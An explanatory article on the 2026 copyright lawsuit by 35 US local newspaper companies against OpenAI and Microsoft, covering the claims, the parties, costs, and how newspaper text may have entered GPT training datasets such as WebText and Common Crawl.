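# The 2026 lawsuit by nearly 400 US local newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft

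## What the newspapers allege and the law they rely on

On 24 June 2026, 35 American newspaper companies brought a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its long-standing investor and partner. The companies ("the publishers" below) own nearly 400 local and regional papers. They accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of copying hundreds of thousands of articles, without permission or payment, to build and run ChatGPT and Microsoft's assistant Copilot. The case, *Richner Communications v. Microsoft* (26-cv-5320), is in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, the federal trial court in Manhattan. It is named after the first plaintiff listed, a Long Island company. Platkin LLP represents all 35 publishers. Its founder, Matthew Platkin, was attorney general of New Jersey from 2022 to 2026, according to Courthouse News' *Newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft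 for mass copyright infringement*.

Richner Communications' *Complaint* (2026), the 55-page document that opened the case, sets out the publishers' accusations. It alleges that automated programs called crawlers copied articles from both the open and paywalled pages of their websites onto the companies' servers. Software then allegedly removed the copyright management information (CMI), which is the title, byline, copyright notice, and terms of use that identify a work and its owner. The publishers say OpenAI trained its models on the stripped text. They allege that the models "memorized" some of it and believe the models have been repeating it to users for years. They also object to retrieval after training, when products such as ChatGPT Search fetch a newspaper's page in answer to a user's question and work its text into the reply.

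A complaint is one side's account, which the plaintiffs must later prove. Many paragraphs in this one begin with "upon information and belief", which means the plaintiffs think something is true but do not know it at first hand. The publishers use the phrase for most of their allegations about OpenAI's removal of CMI, and for their belief that older versions of ChatGPT would have reproduced their articles. They have stronger, though still indirect, evidence that their articles were in the training data. A consultant to their lawyers searched public datasets that resemble OpenAI's and found the papers' text there. The publishers do not explain how the crawlers got past the paywalls.

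The newspapers' law firm alleged the copying of "millions" of articles in its press release, which Insider NJ published as *Coalition of hundreds of local and regional newspapers sues OpenAI and Microsoft* (2026). In the complaint, the lawyers put the number at "hundreds of thousands," which is the figure they will have to defend in court.

### Who is in the case

The plaintiffs are 35 companies that operate nearly 400 news outlets in 33 states. Only the companies are parties to the suit. Press reports have confused these figures. TheWrap's *OpenAI and Microsoft Sued for Mass Copyright Infringement by News Publisher Coalition* described the outlets as "nearly 400 news publishers". Heise online's *ChatGPT and Copilot* gave the correct number of states but counted almost 50 media companies, which the list of plaintiffs does not support. The headline of Financial News' *More Than 400 U.S. Local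 Newspapers Join Joint Legal Action* (2026) overstates the number of newspapers, but the article correctly gives 35 companies. The outlets far outnumber the companies partly because one plaintiff, CherryRoad Media, publishes about 102 papers. The 35 companies do not all have separate owners, since some are parents or subsidiaries of others.

One such family of companies owns the Valley News, a paper on the New Hampshire–Vermont border. The paper's publisher, Newspapers of New Hampshire, and that company's parent, Newspapers of New England, were both plaintiffs in the original complaint of 24 June, and that day's press release names them. The mistaken claim that the paper joined later seems to come from its own coverage. On 1 July, Brooks (2026), in *Valley News joins suit against OpenAI, Microsoft for content theft*, reported that the company that owns the paper "has joined" the case. Brooks's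 *Monitor joins suit against OpenAI, Microsoft for content theft in AI training* (2026) reported the same thing that day in the Concord Monitor, a sister paper. Brooks also dates the complaint to 24 June, so "joined" probably meant only "is part of".

There is no known amended complaint adding publishers to the Richner case, although only the court's docket could rule one out. MLex's August report, *Newspapers file amended US copyright claims against OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026), concerns a separate case brought by eight daily papers owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital. The Seattle Times and Newsday also filed separately, in September.

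The defendants are Microsoft and ten OpenAI entities. There are so many because OpenAI consists of a nonprofit on top of several holding and operating companies. The count may be one too high, since the publishers name both OpenAI, Inc. and the OpenAI Foundation but say that the first became the second in October 2025. They justify suing in Manhattan by citing the defendants' offices and customers in New York, their own papers that operate in the district, such as The New York Amsterdam News, and earlier copyright cases in which OpenAI and Microsoft accepted that court.

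### How a language model learns from text

A large language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. To train one, a developer gathers an enormous body of text, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then works through the text, predicting tokens it has not yet seen; OpenAI's GPT models predict the next one. Suppose an article contains the words "the school board voted to close the library". Given everything before "library", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then computes an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave "library" a probability of 0.9, the error is about 0.1; if it gave 0.01, the error is about 4.6. The program then adjusts the model's parameters,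 the numbers that determine its predictions, to make "library" slightly more likely next time. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. After a vast number of these adjustments, a model can write fluent text on most subjects. Further training on selected material or human feedback, called fine-tuning, shapes how it answers users.

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which nobody can read as articles. But with the right prompt, a model will sometimes reproduce long passages of its training text, which researchers call memorization. Richner Communications and the other publishers conclude that the parameters hold retrievable copies of many works. If a court agrees, the model itself could count as an infringing copy, in addition to the copies OpenAI made when it assembled the data. The publishers challenge every stage at which copying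 might have occurred: collecting the articles, training on them, storing the model, and delivering answers to users. A court could judge these stages differently, so the suit does not depend on any one of them.

### What copyright protects in a news story

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, adapt it, distribute it and display it in public. In a news story, it covers the expression, meaning the reporter's sentences and their arrangement, but not the facts. The US Supreme Court confirmed this in 1991, when it ruled that a company that had collected names and numbers for a telephone directory could not stop a rival from reusing them. So even if a paper's reporter was the only journalist in the room when the school board voted to close the library, the paper does not own the news of the closure. Anyone, including a chatbot's operator, may repeat that news in other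 words, but copyright does cover the reporter's paragraphs.

The rule that copyright does not protect facts is awkward for local papers, because much of what they offer comes from having a reporter at the meeting. Platkin drew on this work when he announced the suit, saying in a statement carried by Insider NJ that AI systems do not evaluate council meetings or investigate local crimes, whereas "Local reporters do." That is a persuasive case for the value of local journalism, but it rests on the part of journalism that copyright protects least. The rule is less of an obstacle to the claims about training, because downloading a whole article copies its sentences as well as its facts, whatever a model later learns from them. OpenAI and Microsoft cannot answer those claims merely by pointing out that anyone may use facts.

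Copyright arises automatically when a reporter writes a story. But the owner of an American work generally must register it before suing for infringement, which means applying to the US Copyright Office and paying a fee. Many small papers never register their articles. The claim about CMI comes from a different law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). Section 1202 forbids knowingly removing CMI to aid or hide infringement. The publishers, in line with common practice, treat this claim as available to owners who haven't registered their work.

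### The three counts

That difference decides who sues whom. A complaint divides its legal claims into counts, and this one has three.

| Count | Claim | Brought by | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Direct copyright infringement: the companies themselves copied and distributed the articles | Five publishers with registered works | Microsoft and all ten OpenAI entities |
| II | Vicarious infringement: a company profited from infringement by another that it had the power to stop | The same five | Microsoft and several OpenAI entities |
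| III | Removal of CMI, under section 1202 of the DMCA | All 35 | The OpenAI entities only |

The five are Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, Inc.; Concord Publishing House; H.S. Gere & Sons; The New Mexican; and Newspapers of New Hampshire, which owns the Valley News. The other thirty publishers sue only under the third count, so they have no claim against Microsoft, even though the complaint's opening pages say both companies' systems stripped CMI. Courthouse News, TheWrap and The Next Web's *Nearly 400 local newspapers sue OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright* all described the suit as three counts of infringement, which doesn't convey that most of the plaintiffs bring only one. If the court throws out the CMI count, thirty of the 35 plaintiffs would have no claims left unless they could add infringement claims over registered works. The publishers have reserved the right to extend their lists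 of such works if pretrial evidence shows that OpenAI and Microsoft copied more of them.

The second row uses "several" because the publishers are inconsistent about the number. They name seven OpenAI entities in the heading of that count but five in the paragraph asserting their liability. One of the seven, "OpenAI Global PBC", is not a defendant and is presumably a mistake for OpenAI Group PBC. The publishers can easily correct this, and it does not change their theory that companies higher in the corporate structure controlled and profited from what those below them did.

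### Fair use and the companies' replies

OpenAI's main answer to suits of this kind is fair use, a rule in US law that permits some copying without the owner's consent, such as quoting a novel in a review. Judges decide which uses qualify by weighing four factors set out in the statute, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Fair use is a defence, so the defendant must raise and prove it, and the Richner publishers do not mention it in their complaint. The Seattle Times and Newsday challenged it from the outset. *Seattle Times v. OpenAI* (2026) summarises the companies' position as a claim that training is "transformative" because it puts the articles to a new purpose distinct from journalism, and rejects that claim. Other news organisations have asked a federal judge in New York not to rule that training on news is fair use, according to Law360's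 *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

OpenAI and Microsoft did not immediately reply when Courthouse News and TheWrap asked for comment on the suit. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri later said that the company's models support innovation, learn from publicly available data and are grounded in fair use, according to a translation of his statement on the Polish technology site CentrumXP. "Publicly available" describes where OpenAI found the text but leaves open who owns it, since an article on a free website is still under copyright. If the publishers can show that crawlers went behind paywalls, the phrase would be inaccurate for those pages. The quoted statement also does not address the removal of CMI, which is the only claim that most of the plaintiffs have. OpenAI has argued its position at more length against The New York Times, and its *Reporting the facts about the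 New York Times' lawsuit* lists giving local newsrooms tools to reach new audiences among the benefits of fair use.

Microsoft did not respond to Bloomberg Law's request for comment, according to CentrumXP, and no public statement from the company about the suit has surfaced.

The publishers rely heavily on OpenAI's statement that developing the leading models of the day "without using copyrighted materials" would be "impossible". Near the start of the complaint, they attribute the words to testimony by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, before the British House of Lords. A later footnote gives the actual source, written evidence that OpenAI submitted to a Lords committee in December 2023. Wildstein (2026), in *Nearly 400 local newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft over alleged copyright theft*, repeated the Altman attribution on the evening of the filing, and other outlets followed. The statement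 is still OpenAI's own, and it shows that the company knew its models depended on copyrighted text. The publishers also call it proof of wilful infringement, but a company that believes fair use covers its training could say the same thing without admitting that it broke the law.

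## Who the publishers are and why they sued together

The 35 publishers range from a company with three employees to a chain with about 1,400. The complaint gives each company's staff, circulation and history but not its revenue. The table below shows the range, with the three subsidiaries of Newspapers of New England combined in one row.

| Company | What it publishes | Employees | Circulation |
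|---|---|---|---|
| The Ogden Newspapers | Papers in 17 states | about 1,400 | 300,000 in print |
| WEHCO Newspapers | Papers in Arkansas, Texas and Tennessee | about 602 | 67,609 paid |
| CherryRoad Media | About 102 outlets in 19 states | about 300 | 60,000 |
| Newspapers of New England | Concord Monitor, Valley News, Daily Hampshire Gazette and others | about 175 | 31,100 paid |
| Community Impact Newspaper | 37 outlets around Austin, Houston, Dallas and San Antonio | about 165 | 2 million |
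| Richner Communications | Long Island Herald, The Riverdale Press and others | about 150 | not given |
| The New Mexican | Santa Fe New Mexican | 150 | 15,500 paid |
| Iowa Information | 13 outlets, including the N'West Iowa Review | more than 85 | 18,000 |
| AmNews | The New York Amsterdam News | about 18, plus 46 freelancers | 106,000 a month, print and digital |
| Rust Publishing ID | Mountain Home News, Idaho | 6 | 1,170 |
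| Rye Media Partners | The Rye Record, New York | 3 | 10,500 |

The circulation figures are hard to compare because some companies count only paying subscribers and others include free copies. Community Impact, which mails free papers to homes, reports a higher circulation than all the other stated figures combined. Staff numbers are a better guide to size. They add up to roughly 4,200 people, assuming that WEHCO's figure includes the 265 at its subsidiary, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Ogden employs a third of them, and Ogden, WEHCO and CherryRoad together employ more than half. Twelve of the 35 companies have fewer than 25 employees each.

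Some of the smallest companies seem to belong to larger groups. The Mountain Home News serves a county in Idaho, but its publisher has its head office in Cape Girardeau, Missouri. So do four other plaintiffs, two of which also have "Rust" in their names. The five have 147 employees between them. Three more plaintiffs share the name AIM Media, and two share the name Straus. If a shared name or head office means a shared owner, the 35 companies form about two dozen groups.

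Dudley (2026), in *Local newspapers’ AI lawsuit is a righteous battle*, quotes the publishers' lawyer, Matthew Platkin, who calls his clients "largely mom-and-pop operations" and contrasts them with papers that hedge funds own. That description mostly fits the companies; even Ogden has belonged to one family since 1890. But most of the nearly 400 papers belong to companies that own several, and some of those companies are sizeable chains.

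Newspapers owned by chains can still have small staffs. CherryRoad's figures work out to about three employees and fewer than 600 copies per outlet.

### What the publishers say they want

The publishers mostly want to be paid. Zack Richner of the family-owned Richner Communications told Dudley that publishers "are not anti-innovation or anti-progress" and that AI tools may help journalists do their jobs. He objects that the AI companies built those tools on the work of newspaper staff and share none of the proceeds.

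Jeremy Gulban, the technology entrepreneur behind CherryRoad, started buying newspapers in 2020 and sees the suit as a chance to avoid repeating an old mistake. Gulban said newspapers spent billions on websites that were supposed to earn money from advertising and subscriptions, and now AI companies look set to earn it instead. Gulban, who was not in the business in the early 2000s, often hears from people who were that papers "gave away the content and hoped for the best". This time, Gulban said, publishers feel they must have more control.

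The papers' lawyer objects that they have been excluded from deals with AI companies. Some large news organisations had already chosen to make such deals instead of suing. Axios' *Major U.S. newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for copyright infringement* (2024) named the Financial Times, the Associated Press and Axel Springer among those with paid deals worth millions of dollars a year. Small papers got no such offers, according to Dudley, and Platkin said that they are "not at the table". On this account, small papers are suing to make AI companies negotiate with them.

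Dudley is not a neutral source. The headline of the July column calls the suit "a righteous battle", and Dudley works for The Seattle Times, which sued OpenAI itself two months later.

Newspapers of New England made its case to readers in its own newspapers. In the Concord Monitor, Brooks quoted the complaint's warning that the AI boom will be "a death knell for local journalism" unless courts hold OpenAI and Microsoft accountable. In the Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Gazette parent company joins suit against copying of material for training AI* (Merzbach, 2026) reported that the suit accuses the companies of significantly harming the local news industry. The N'West Iowa Review and the Santa Fe New Mexican do not seem to have published their own reasons for suing.

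Microsoft did not comment at first, but by 10 July it had sent Dudley a statement saying that the claims repeat those in earlier cases and lack merit, and that it would defend itself vigorously. It added that AI tools "are not a substitute for the vital role" of journalists and local news organisations. The publishers would agree that AI cannot fill that role, but they fear that readers and advertisers will treat the tools as a substitute anyway.

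### What it costs, and what a coalition changes

The New York Times has spent more than $28 million since 2023 on its own case against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Dudley. No small weekly could pay for that. The Mountain Home News, for example, has a circulation of about 1,170. If every copy went to a subscriber paying $60 a year (a guess, since the publishers do not give prices), subscriptions would bring in about $70,000. Even if advertising and other income raised the total to ten times that, the Times's legal bill would equal 40 years of the weekly's revenue.

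Sharing the bill reduces what each publisher owes, but the amount depends on how they split it. An equal split of $28 million among 35 companies would be $800,000 each, still more than that generous estimate of the Idaho paper's yearly income. A split by number of employees would be about $40,000 for the Mountain Home News, $20,000 for The Rye Record and more than $9 million for Ogden.

The publishers may not be paying legal fees as the case proceeds. Plaintiffs' lawyers often work on contingency, charging nothing if the case fails and taking a share of the money recovered, commonly about a third, if it succeeds. The announcement from the publishers' law firm, Platkin LLP, which Insider NJ carried, gives no fee terms. If the firm is working on contingency, the papers are risking little money, while the firm has to finance years of litigation itself.

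Suing together saves the publishers money mainly because 35 separate suits would have repeated much of the same work. Every publisher faces the same expensive questions: how OpenAI gathered its data, what its software removed from the articles, and whether fair use covers training. One consultant, for example, searched the public datasets for all of them. Their evidence that ChatGPT can repeat news articles comes from tests that The New York Times and other plaintiffs ran and paid for in their own cases.

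Adding more papers costs even less, as a second filing in September showed. Pramas (2026), in *Editor's Note*, announced that Platkin LLP had just filed a complaint in the same court for 26 more publishers, including the Boston Institute for Nonprofit Journalism. By Pramas's account, the firm now represents 60 publishers with more than 500 outlets. The Shoestring, a small news site in western Massachusetts, is also among the 26. Zayatz (2026), in *The Shoestring, other news publishers sue OpenAI and Microsoft*, quotes a passage from the new complaint that matches the opening of the June one almost word for word. The Shoestring's stake is only about 68,000 tokens of text, roughly the length of a short novel, and it seems unlikely that a law firm would take on OpenAI for that alone.

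Zayatz describes the September group's case as a separate suit that follows the June one. Pramas describes the group as joining the June suit, which doesn't quite fit, since Pramas also mentions a new complaint. The headline's term "class-action" doesn't quite fit either. In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, including people who have never heard of the case, but Richner and the other June publishers are each suing in their own name. A local paper that stayed out would therefore receive nothing directly from a win. Dudley hopes a victory or a good settlement would set a pattern for paying the rest.

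Although the publishers sued together, each must still show that OpenAI copied that publisher's articles or removed copyright information from them. The five registered publishers have extra infringement counts, so they could gain from a ruling that doesn't help the other thirty. That could complicate a settlement, because under the professional rules for lawyers, a firm representing several clients in one case may not accept a joint settlement unless each client agrees in writing after learning what the others would get. Companies as different as Ogden and The Rye Record may not want the same deal.

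### A new firm with a first copyright case

Platkin founded the firm in January 2026, according to Pramas, about five months before it filed the suit. *Platkin firm joins the AI copyright lawsuits* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks such cases, lists Platkin and four colleagues as the publishers' lawyers. Three of the four came from the New Jersey attorney general's office. Angela Cai was its third-ranking official and oversaw civil litigation, Aaron Haier advised on consumer protection, technology and antitrust cases, and Ravi Ramanathan ran a unit that enforced firearms law. The fourth, Conor Bradley, was a trial lawyer in the US Justice Department's antitrust division.

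According to the blog, this is the 121st lawsuit against AI companies and Platkin LLP's first AI copyright case. The lawyers' listed experience is in suing companies on behalf of the public, which is useful for assembling a large group of plaintiffs and presenting their case to the press. It is weaker evidence that they know copyright law well, and the arguments over fair use and section 1202 are technical. In 2024, Alden Global Capital's dailies made the more conventional choice of hiring one of the two law firms already working for the Times.

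The firm can learn from many earlier filings, but it faces two of the richest companies in the world. Zayatz notes that the Justice Department has also filed a brief supporting OpenAI and Microsoft in the Times's case, arguing that the United States has a strong interest in a competitive AI industry.

### Why they filed in 2026 and not in 2023

The Times sued in December 2023 and Alden's papers in April 2024, but the Richner publishers waited until June 2026. In their complaint, they attribute the delay to secrecy, saying that OpenAI stopped disclosing meaningful information about its training data with GPT-3 in 2020 and that copyright holders took years to discover that their work was in the data.

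That explains less than it seems to, because a consultant could have run the same searches in 2023 or earlier. The publishers' list of what went into GPT-3 comes from a paper OpenAI published in 2020, which names Common Crawl. The consultant found the newspapers' text in OpenWebText, an imitation of OpenAI's WebText that outside researchers released in 2019, and in C4, which other researchers documented in 2021.

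The publishers also have a legal reason to stress secrecy. A copyright owner has three years to sue, and federal courts in New York generally count from when the owner discovered the infringement or, with reasonable care, should have discovered it. A later discovery date lets the publishers sue over older infringement. The same rule gave them a reason not to wait much longer. By the end of 2026, three years would have passed since the Times's widely reported suit, and OpenAI could have argued that any newspaper owner should have started asking questions when the Times sued.

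Other changes probably mattered more. Richner Communications and the other publishers point out that similar suits against the same companies had survived motions to dismiss "largely intact", which made a new one less risky. Dudley writes that technology companies and their allies had defeated federal and state bills to help publishers get paid, so the courts looked like the best remaining option. The firm that brought the publishers together did not exist until 2026, because its founder was still New Jersey's attorney general. Small papers with no legal department may have needed someone to organise them.

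OpenAI had also become a richer target. The publishers note that it was valued at $852 billion and that in June 2026 it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A company preparing to do so has some reason to settle large claims before investors examine them. Whether this influenced the publishers' timing is guesswork.

### A decline that began before chatbots

Local newspapers were closing in large numbers long before ChatGPT. Northwestern University's Medill School counted 8,891 newspapers in the United States in 2005 and 6,377 in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released the chatbot. Dudley put the number at roughly 5,400 in July 2026. By those figures, about seven in ten of the papers lost since 2005 were gone before ChatGPT's release. The comparison is rough because the two counts may define a newspaper differently.

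By 2023, newspapers had also lost about two-thirds of the journalists they had in 2005, according to Medill. Its 2025 report recorded 136 newspaper closures in a year and 213 counties with no local news source, which researchers call news deserts.

The main cause of the decline was the loss of advertising, as classified notices moved to free websites and other advertisers moved to search engines and social networks. Zayatz, although a plaintiff's editor, acknowledges this and calls the AI companies "only the latest players" to profit from the public's wish to be informed. By Zayatz's account, Google and Facebook first became the places where people found local news, then filled their pages with sponsored and addictive material that kept the audience for themselves. Most of the decline happened before chatbots arrived, so they cannot have caused it, but they could be making it worse. Weakened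 papers are also less able to absorb a further loss of readers or licence fees.

Winning may not save many papers. Dudley, who is on the publishers' side, says the suit is "not a silver bullet" and that the industry needs many other things. Pramas expects "a long road" before any money arrives, and a weekly with three employees may not last that long. A single payment for past copying would also do little to replace lost annual advertising income. Regular licence fees would help more, but awarding damages would not create a licensing scheme, and OpenAI could still decide it doesn't need a particular paper.

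Any award would go to the companies that own the papers. Copyright law would not require a chain to spend the money on reporters, so the chain could use it to pay off debt or buy more newspapers instead.

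## How local articles are said to have entered the training data

According to the publishers, an article that a local paper posted online in, say, spring 2017 could have reached OpenAI in two main ways. A Reddit user might have linked to it, and OpenAI's software then followed the link and copied the page. Or Common Crawl, a nonprofit that keeps a public archive of billions of web pages, might have copied it, and OpenAI then downloaded the archive. OpenAI's researchers described both routes in papers from 2019 and 2020 on GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI replaced those models years ago, but it has published nothing as detailed about any later model.

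### From a newspaper's website to a training run

The first route was through Reddit. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, wanted varied text for GPT-2 but found too much of Common Crawl unintelligible. They built WebText from every outbound Reddit link with at least three karma, the points that users give each other's posts. They took the points as a sign that somebody had found the page interesting, educational or just funny. The 45 million links ran up to December 2017 and yielded slightly more than 8 million documents after the researchers removed duplicates, Wikipedia pages and other unwanted text. For GPT-3, OpenAI used an enlarged version, WebText2, which added links from January to October 2018 and contained 20.3 million documents, according to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Few people outside a town link to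 a story about its library, so this route favoured local stories that had already attracted readers elsewhere.

Common Crawl is much less selective. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown and colleagues (2020) reported downloading 41 monthly Common Crawl snapshots from 2016 to 2019. They kept 570 gigabytes of the 45 terabytes of compressed text, or just over 1%.

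A web page is a file of code that mixes the story with menus, advertisements and scripts, so software has to extract the story. OpenAI used two public programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, to do this for WebText, and the publishers blame those programs for the loss of bylines and copyright notices. Brown and colleagues name no extraction tool for Common Crawl and describe what they downloaded as plain text.

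OpenAI then filtered the pages for quality. It trained a classifier, a program that sorts documents, to tell pages like those in WebText and Wikipedia from ordinary Common Crawl pages. The classifier gave each page a score *s*, and OpenAI kept the page only if a random number was higher than 1 − *s*. The random numbers followed a Pareto distribution, in which large values are rare. With OpenAI's settings, the chance of keeping a page was 1/(2 − *s*)⁹, which is 100% for a score of 1, 42% for 0.9 and less than 3% for 0.5. Whether OpenAI kept the library story therefore depended partly on how much it resembled pages that Reddit users liked, and partly on chance. OpenAI also removed documents that overlapped heavily with others, so if a chain had run the story on five of its sites, perhaps one copy remained.

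A tokenizer then cut the text into tokens. OpenAI's tokenizer starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, the basic unit of computer storage, and builds longer tokens by repeatedly joining adjacent ones that often occur together. GPT-2's vocabulary had 50,257 tokens. A common word like "library" is usually a single token, while the name of a small town may be split into several.

Finally, OpenAI decided how often to use each collection. GPT-3 worked through 300 billion tokens in training, in these proportions:

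| Dataset | Share of training | Average number of passes | Size in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2 | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

OpenAI considered WebText2 better text than the filtered Common Crawl, so it trained GPT-3 on a story from WebText2 about three times but used less than half of the Common Crawl text. A local story from Common Crawl could therefore pass every filter and be stored on OpenAI's servers without ever being used to train GPT-3. If it was used, its 600 or so tokens made up about one part in 500 million of the training text each time it was used.

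### What OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI disclosed less about its training data after GPT-3. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company expressly withheld details of how it had built the dataset. In August 2025, it published only a very brief description of GPT-5's training data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

California has required developers to publish summaries of their training data since January 2026. In its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, OpenAI acknowledges using data "that may be protected by copyright", but the law firm Goodwin (2026) pointed out that OpenAI identified no specific dataset.

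In June the publishers alleged, on information and belief, that OpenAI was still training on Common Crawl. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), produced under the European Union's AI Act, confirmed that the company had used Common Crawl text for that model. OpenAI has made the same disclosure for GPT-5.5, which the publishers had called its latest model, and in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Astra's training text exceeded 10 trillion tokens, at least 20 times the size of GPT-3's five datasets together. OpenAI also describes the websites that it crawled itself, but only in broad groups such as technical repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", and it does not list news as a group.

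OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) states that some of the Common Crawl pages OpenAI used contained news articles, as did some of the datasets it built itself. The brief, dated 4 September, is from the consolidated OpenAI litigation, a group of older copyright cases in the same court that includes those of The New York Times and Alden's dailies. OpenAI's statement establishes that it trained on news, but the Richner publishers still have to show that their own articles were used.

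### What the publishers' consultant counted

The publishers had no access to OpenAI's data when they sued, so their lawyers' consultant searched two public substitutes: C4 and OpenWebText, an imitation of WebText. Researchers at Google made C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, by cleaning up the English text in Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. The consultant found text from 21 publishers in OpenWebText and from 33 in C4. The table gives the counts for the largest contributors to C4, for the five registered publishers (marked with an asterisk), and for AIM Media Indiana, whose two figures differ widely.

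| Publisher | Tokens in C4 | Share of the C4 count | Tokens in OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Ogden Newspapers | 71,039,148 | 55.0% | none listed |
| CherryRoad Media | 15,854,582 | 12.3% | 550,205 |
| AIM Media Midwest | 15,119,562 | 11.7% | 158,658 |
| WEHCO Newspapers | 6,346,220 | 4.9% | 179,415 |
| Richner Communications | 2,963,190 | 2.3% | none listed |
| Newspapers of New Hampshire* | 2,346,200 | 1.8% | 142,467 |
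| Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* | 2,096,772 | 1.6% | 138,144 |
| Concord Publishing House* | 1,976,747 | 1.5% | none listed |
| H.S. Gere & Sons* | 1,207,887 | 0.9% | 106,853 |
| AIM Media Indiana | 1,487 | under 0.01% | 891,256 |
| The New Mexican* | 334 | under 0.01% | 14,848 |
| All others | 10,262,785 | 7.9% | 1,198,311 |
| Total | 129,214,914 | 100% | 3,380,157 |

Richner Communications and the other publishers put the C4 total at "more than 115 million" tokens. That is true, but their own rows add up to about 129 million, and they do not explain the difference. Double counting could account for 2.1 million of it, since WEHCO's row may already include the tokens of its subsidiary, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Counting those once would still leave about 127 million.

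Ogden supplies more than half of the text, and Ogden, CherryRoad and AIM Media Midwest together supply 79%, but none of the three brings an infringement claim. The five registered publishers, which do bring infringement claims, account for about 7.6 million tokens, or 6%. The New Mexican's text in C4 amounts to less than one page of average length. OpenWebText contains more of its text, enough for perhaps 15 articles.

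*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that C4 contains 156 billion tokens from 365 million web pages. The publishers' sites therefore supplied about 0.08% of those tokens, or one in every 1,200. This share is approximate because different tokenizers give different counts for the same text. Dodge and colleagues used spaCy, and the publishers do not name the tokenizer their consultant used.

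A page in C4 has about 427 tokens on average, so 129 million tokens would be roughly 300,000 pages. That is consistent with the allegation that OpenAI copied "hundreds of thousands" of articles, provided that most of the pages are articles and the publishers own them. Newspaper websites also carry agency reports, syndicated columns and press releases, whose copyright usually belongs to someone else. The consultant counted text by website, so the totals probably include some of that material.

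A share of 0.08% is no defence to a claim of copying, because an owner has to prove that OpenAI copied a work, not that the work made up much of the data.

### How far the substitutes can be trusted

OpenWebText is the closer match to WebText. In *Open WebText*, Gokaslan and Cohen describe starting, as OpenAI did, with links posted on Reddit. But they downloaded the pages later, when some had probably changed or disappeared, and extracted the text using only the Newspaper tool. A story in OpenWebText was probably in WebText too, but confirming that would require checking WebText itself.

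C4 is a weaker guide because Google's researchers filtered Common Crawl differently from OpenAI. They applied fixed rules, such as deleting any page with fewer than five sentences or with a word from a list of obscenities. Those rules would delete a court report that quoted a defendant's swearing, though OpenAI's classifier might keep it. They could also keep a dull page of meeting notices that the classifier would almost certainly reject. In one passage the publishers call C4 "a snapshot of the Common Crawl dataset that OpenAI used", which overstates the connection.

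At least one difference between C4 and OpenAI's data helps the publishers' case. C4 comes from a single monthly snapshot of Common Crawl, while OpenAI downloaded 41, probably including that one, though Brown and colleagues do not list them. If the publishers' sites made up the same share of OpenAI's filtered Common Crawl as of C4, they would have supplied about 340 million of its 410 billion tokens, and GPT-3 would have trained on about 150 million of those. This projection is rough because OpenAI favored pages resembling WebText, which could have raised or lowered the publishers' share.

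The consultant's two searches also show that a publisher's token count in one dataset can be a poor guide to its count in another. AIM Media Indiana has about 600 times as many tokens in OpenWebText as in C4, although C4 is a much larger dataset. Ogden has by far the largest C4 count but no row for OpenWebText. Casa Grande Valley Newspapers, an Arizona company, appears only in OpenWebText.

Even so, it is very unlikely that OpenAI's data contained nothing from a publisher with thousands of pages in C4. Suppose each page had only a one-in-ten chance of passing OpenAI's filters. For a publisher with just 100 pages, the chance that none got through would be about 1 in 38,000. This calculation treats the pages as independent, but pages from the same site tend to resemble each other, so the real chance would be higher. Any single article, however, would still have only a one-in-ten chance of being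 included. The five registered publishers have to prove that particular registered works were copied, so they need better evidence than this.

The datasets' age is another limit. C4 contains nothing published after April 2019, and OpenWebText dates from the same year. The publishers have no counts for the seven years of local reporting between then and the lawsuit. For that period, they have to rely on OpenAI's continued use of Common Crawl and on whatever OpenAI's own crawlers collected.

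### What searches of OpenAI's real data have found

News companies in the consolidated OpenAI litigation have more direct evidence, because their experts could examine OpenAI's actual training data. Five of them claim that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed more than 10.8 million works, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. OpenAI says those companies' own experts found only 6.3 million of the works in its training data, and that no evidence shows it copied the remaining 4.5 million.

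OpenAI cites these figures in its defence, but they are also the best available sign that the Richner publishers are right about the general practice. Experts with access to the data matched millions of news articles but failed to match about four in ten, which is a reason not to assume that OpenAI had any particular story.

The proportion for local papers could be quite different. The Times's articles go back to 1928, and two-thirds of them appeared before 1981, so many may never have had an ordinary web page for a crawler to find. But OpenAI also obtained a research collection containing nearly every Times article from 1987 to mid-2007. The Richner publishers do not allege that OpenAI obtained a similar collection of their articles.

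Matching an article to a copy also involves judgement. The Times and Alden's papers are asking for a ruling without trial only on articles that meet a strict test. At least 80% of an article's three-word sequences must appear in OpenAI's or Microsoft's copy, and the two texts must share a run of 16 words. Their experts removed quotations before comparing the texts, so that independently written articles would not seem copied because they quoted the same person. Local papers would need a similar rule, particularly for stories that several papers in a chain had published in slightly different versions.

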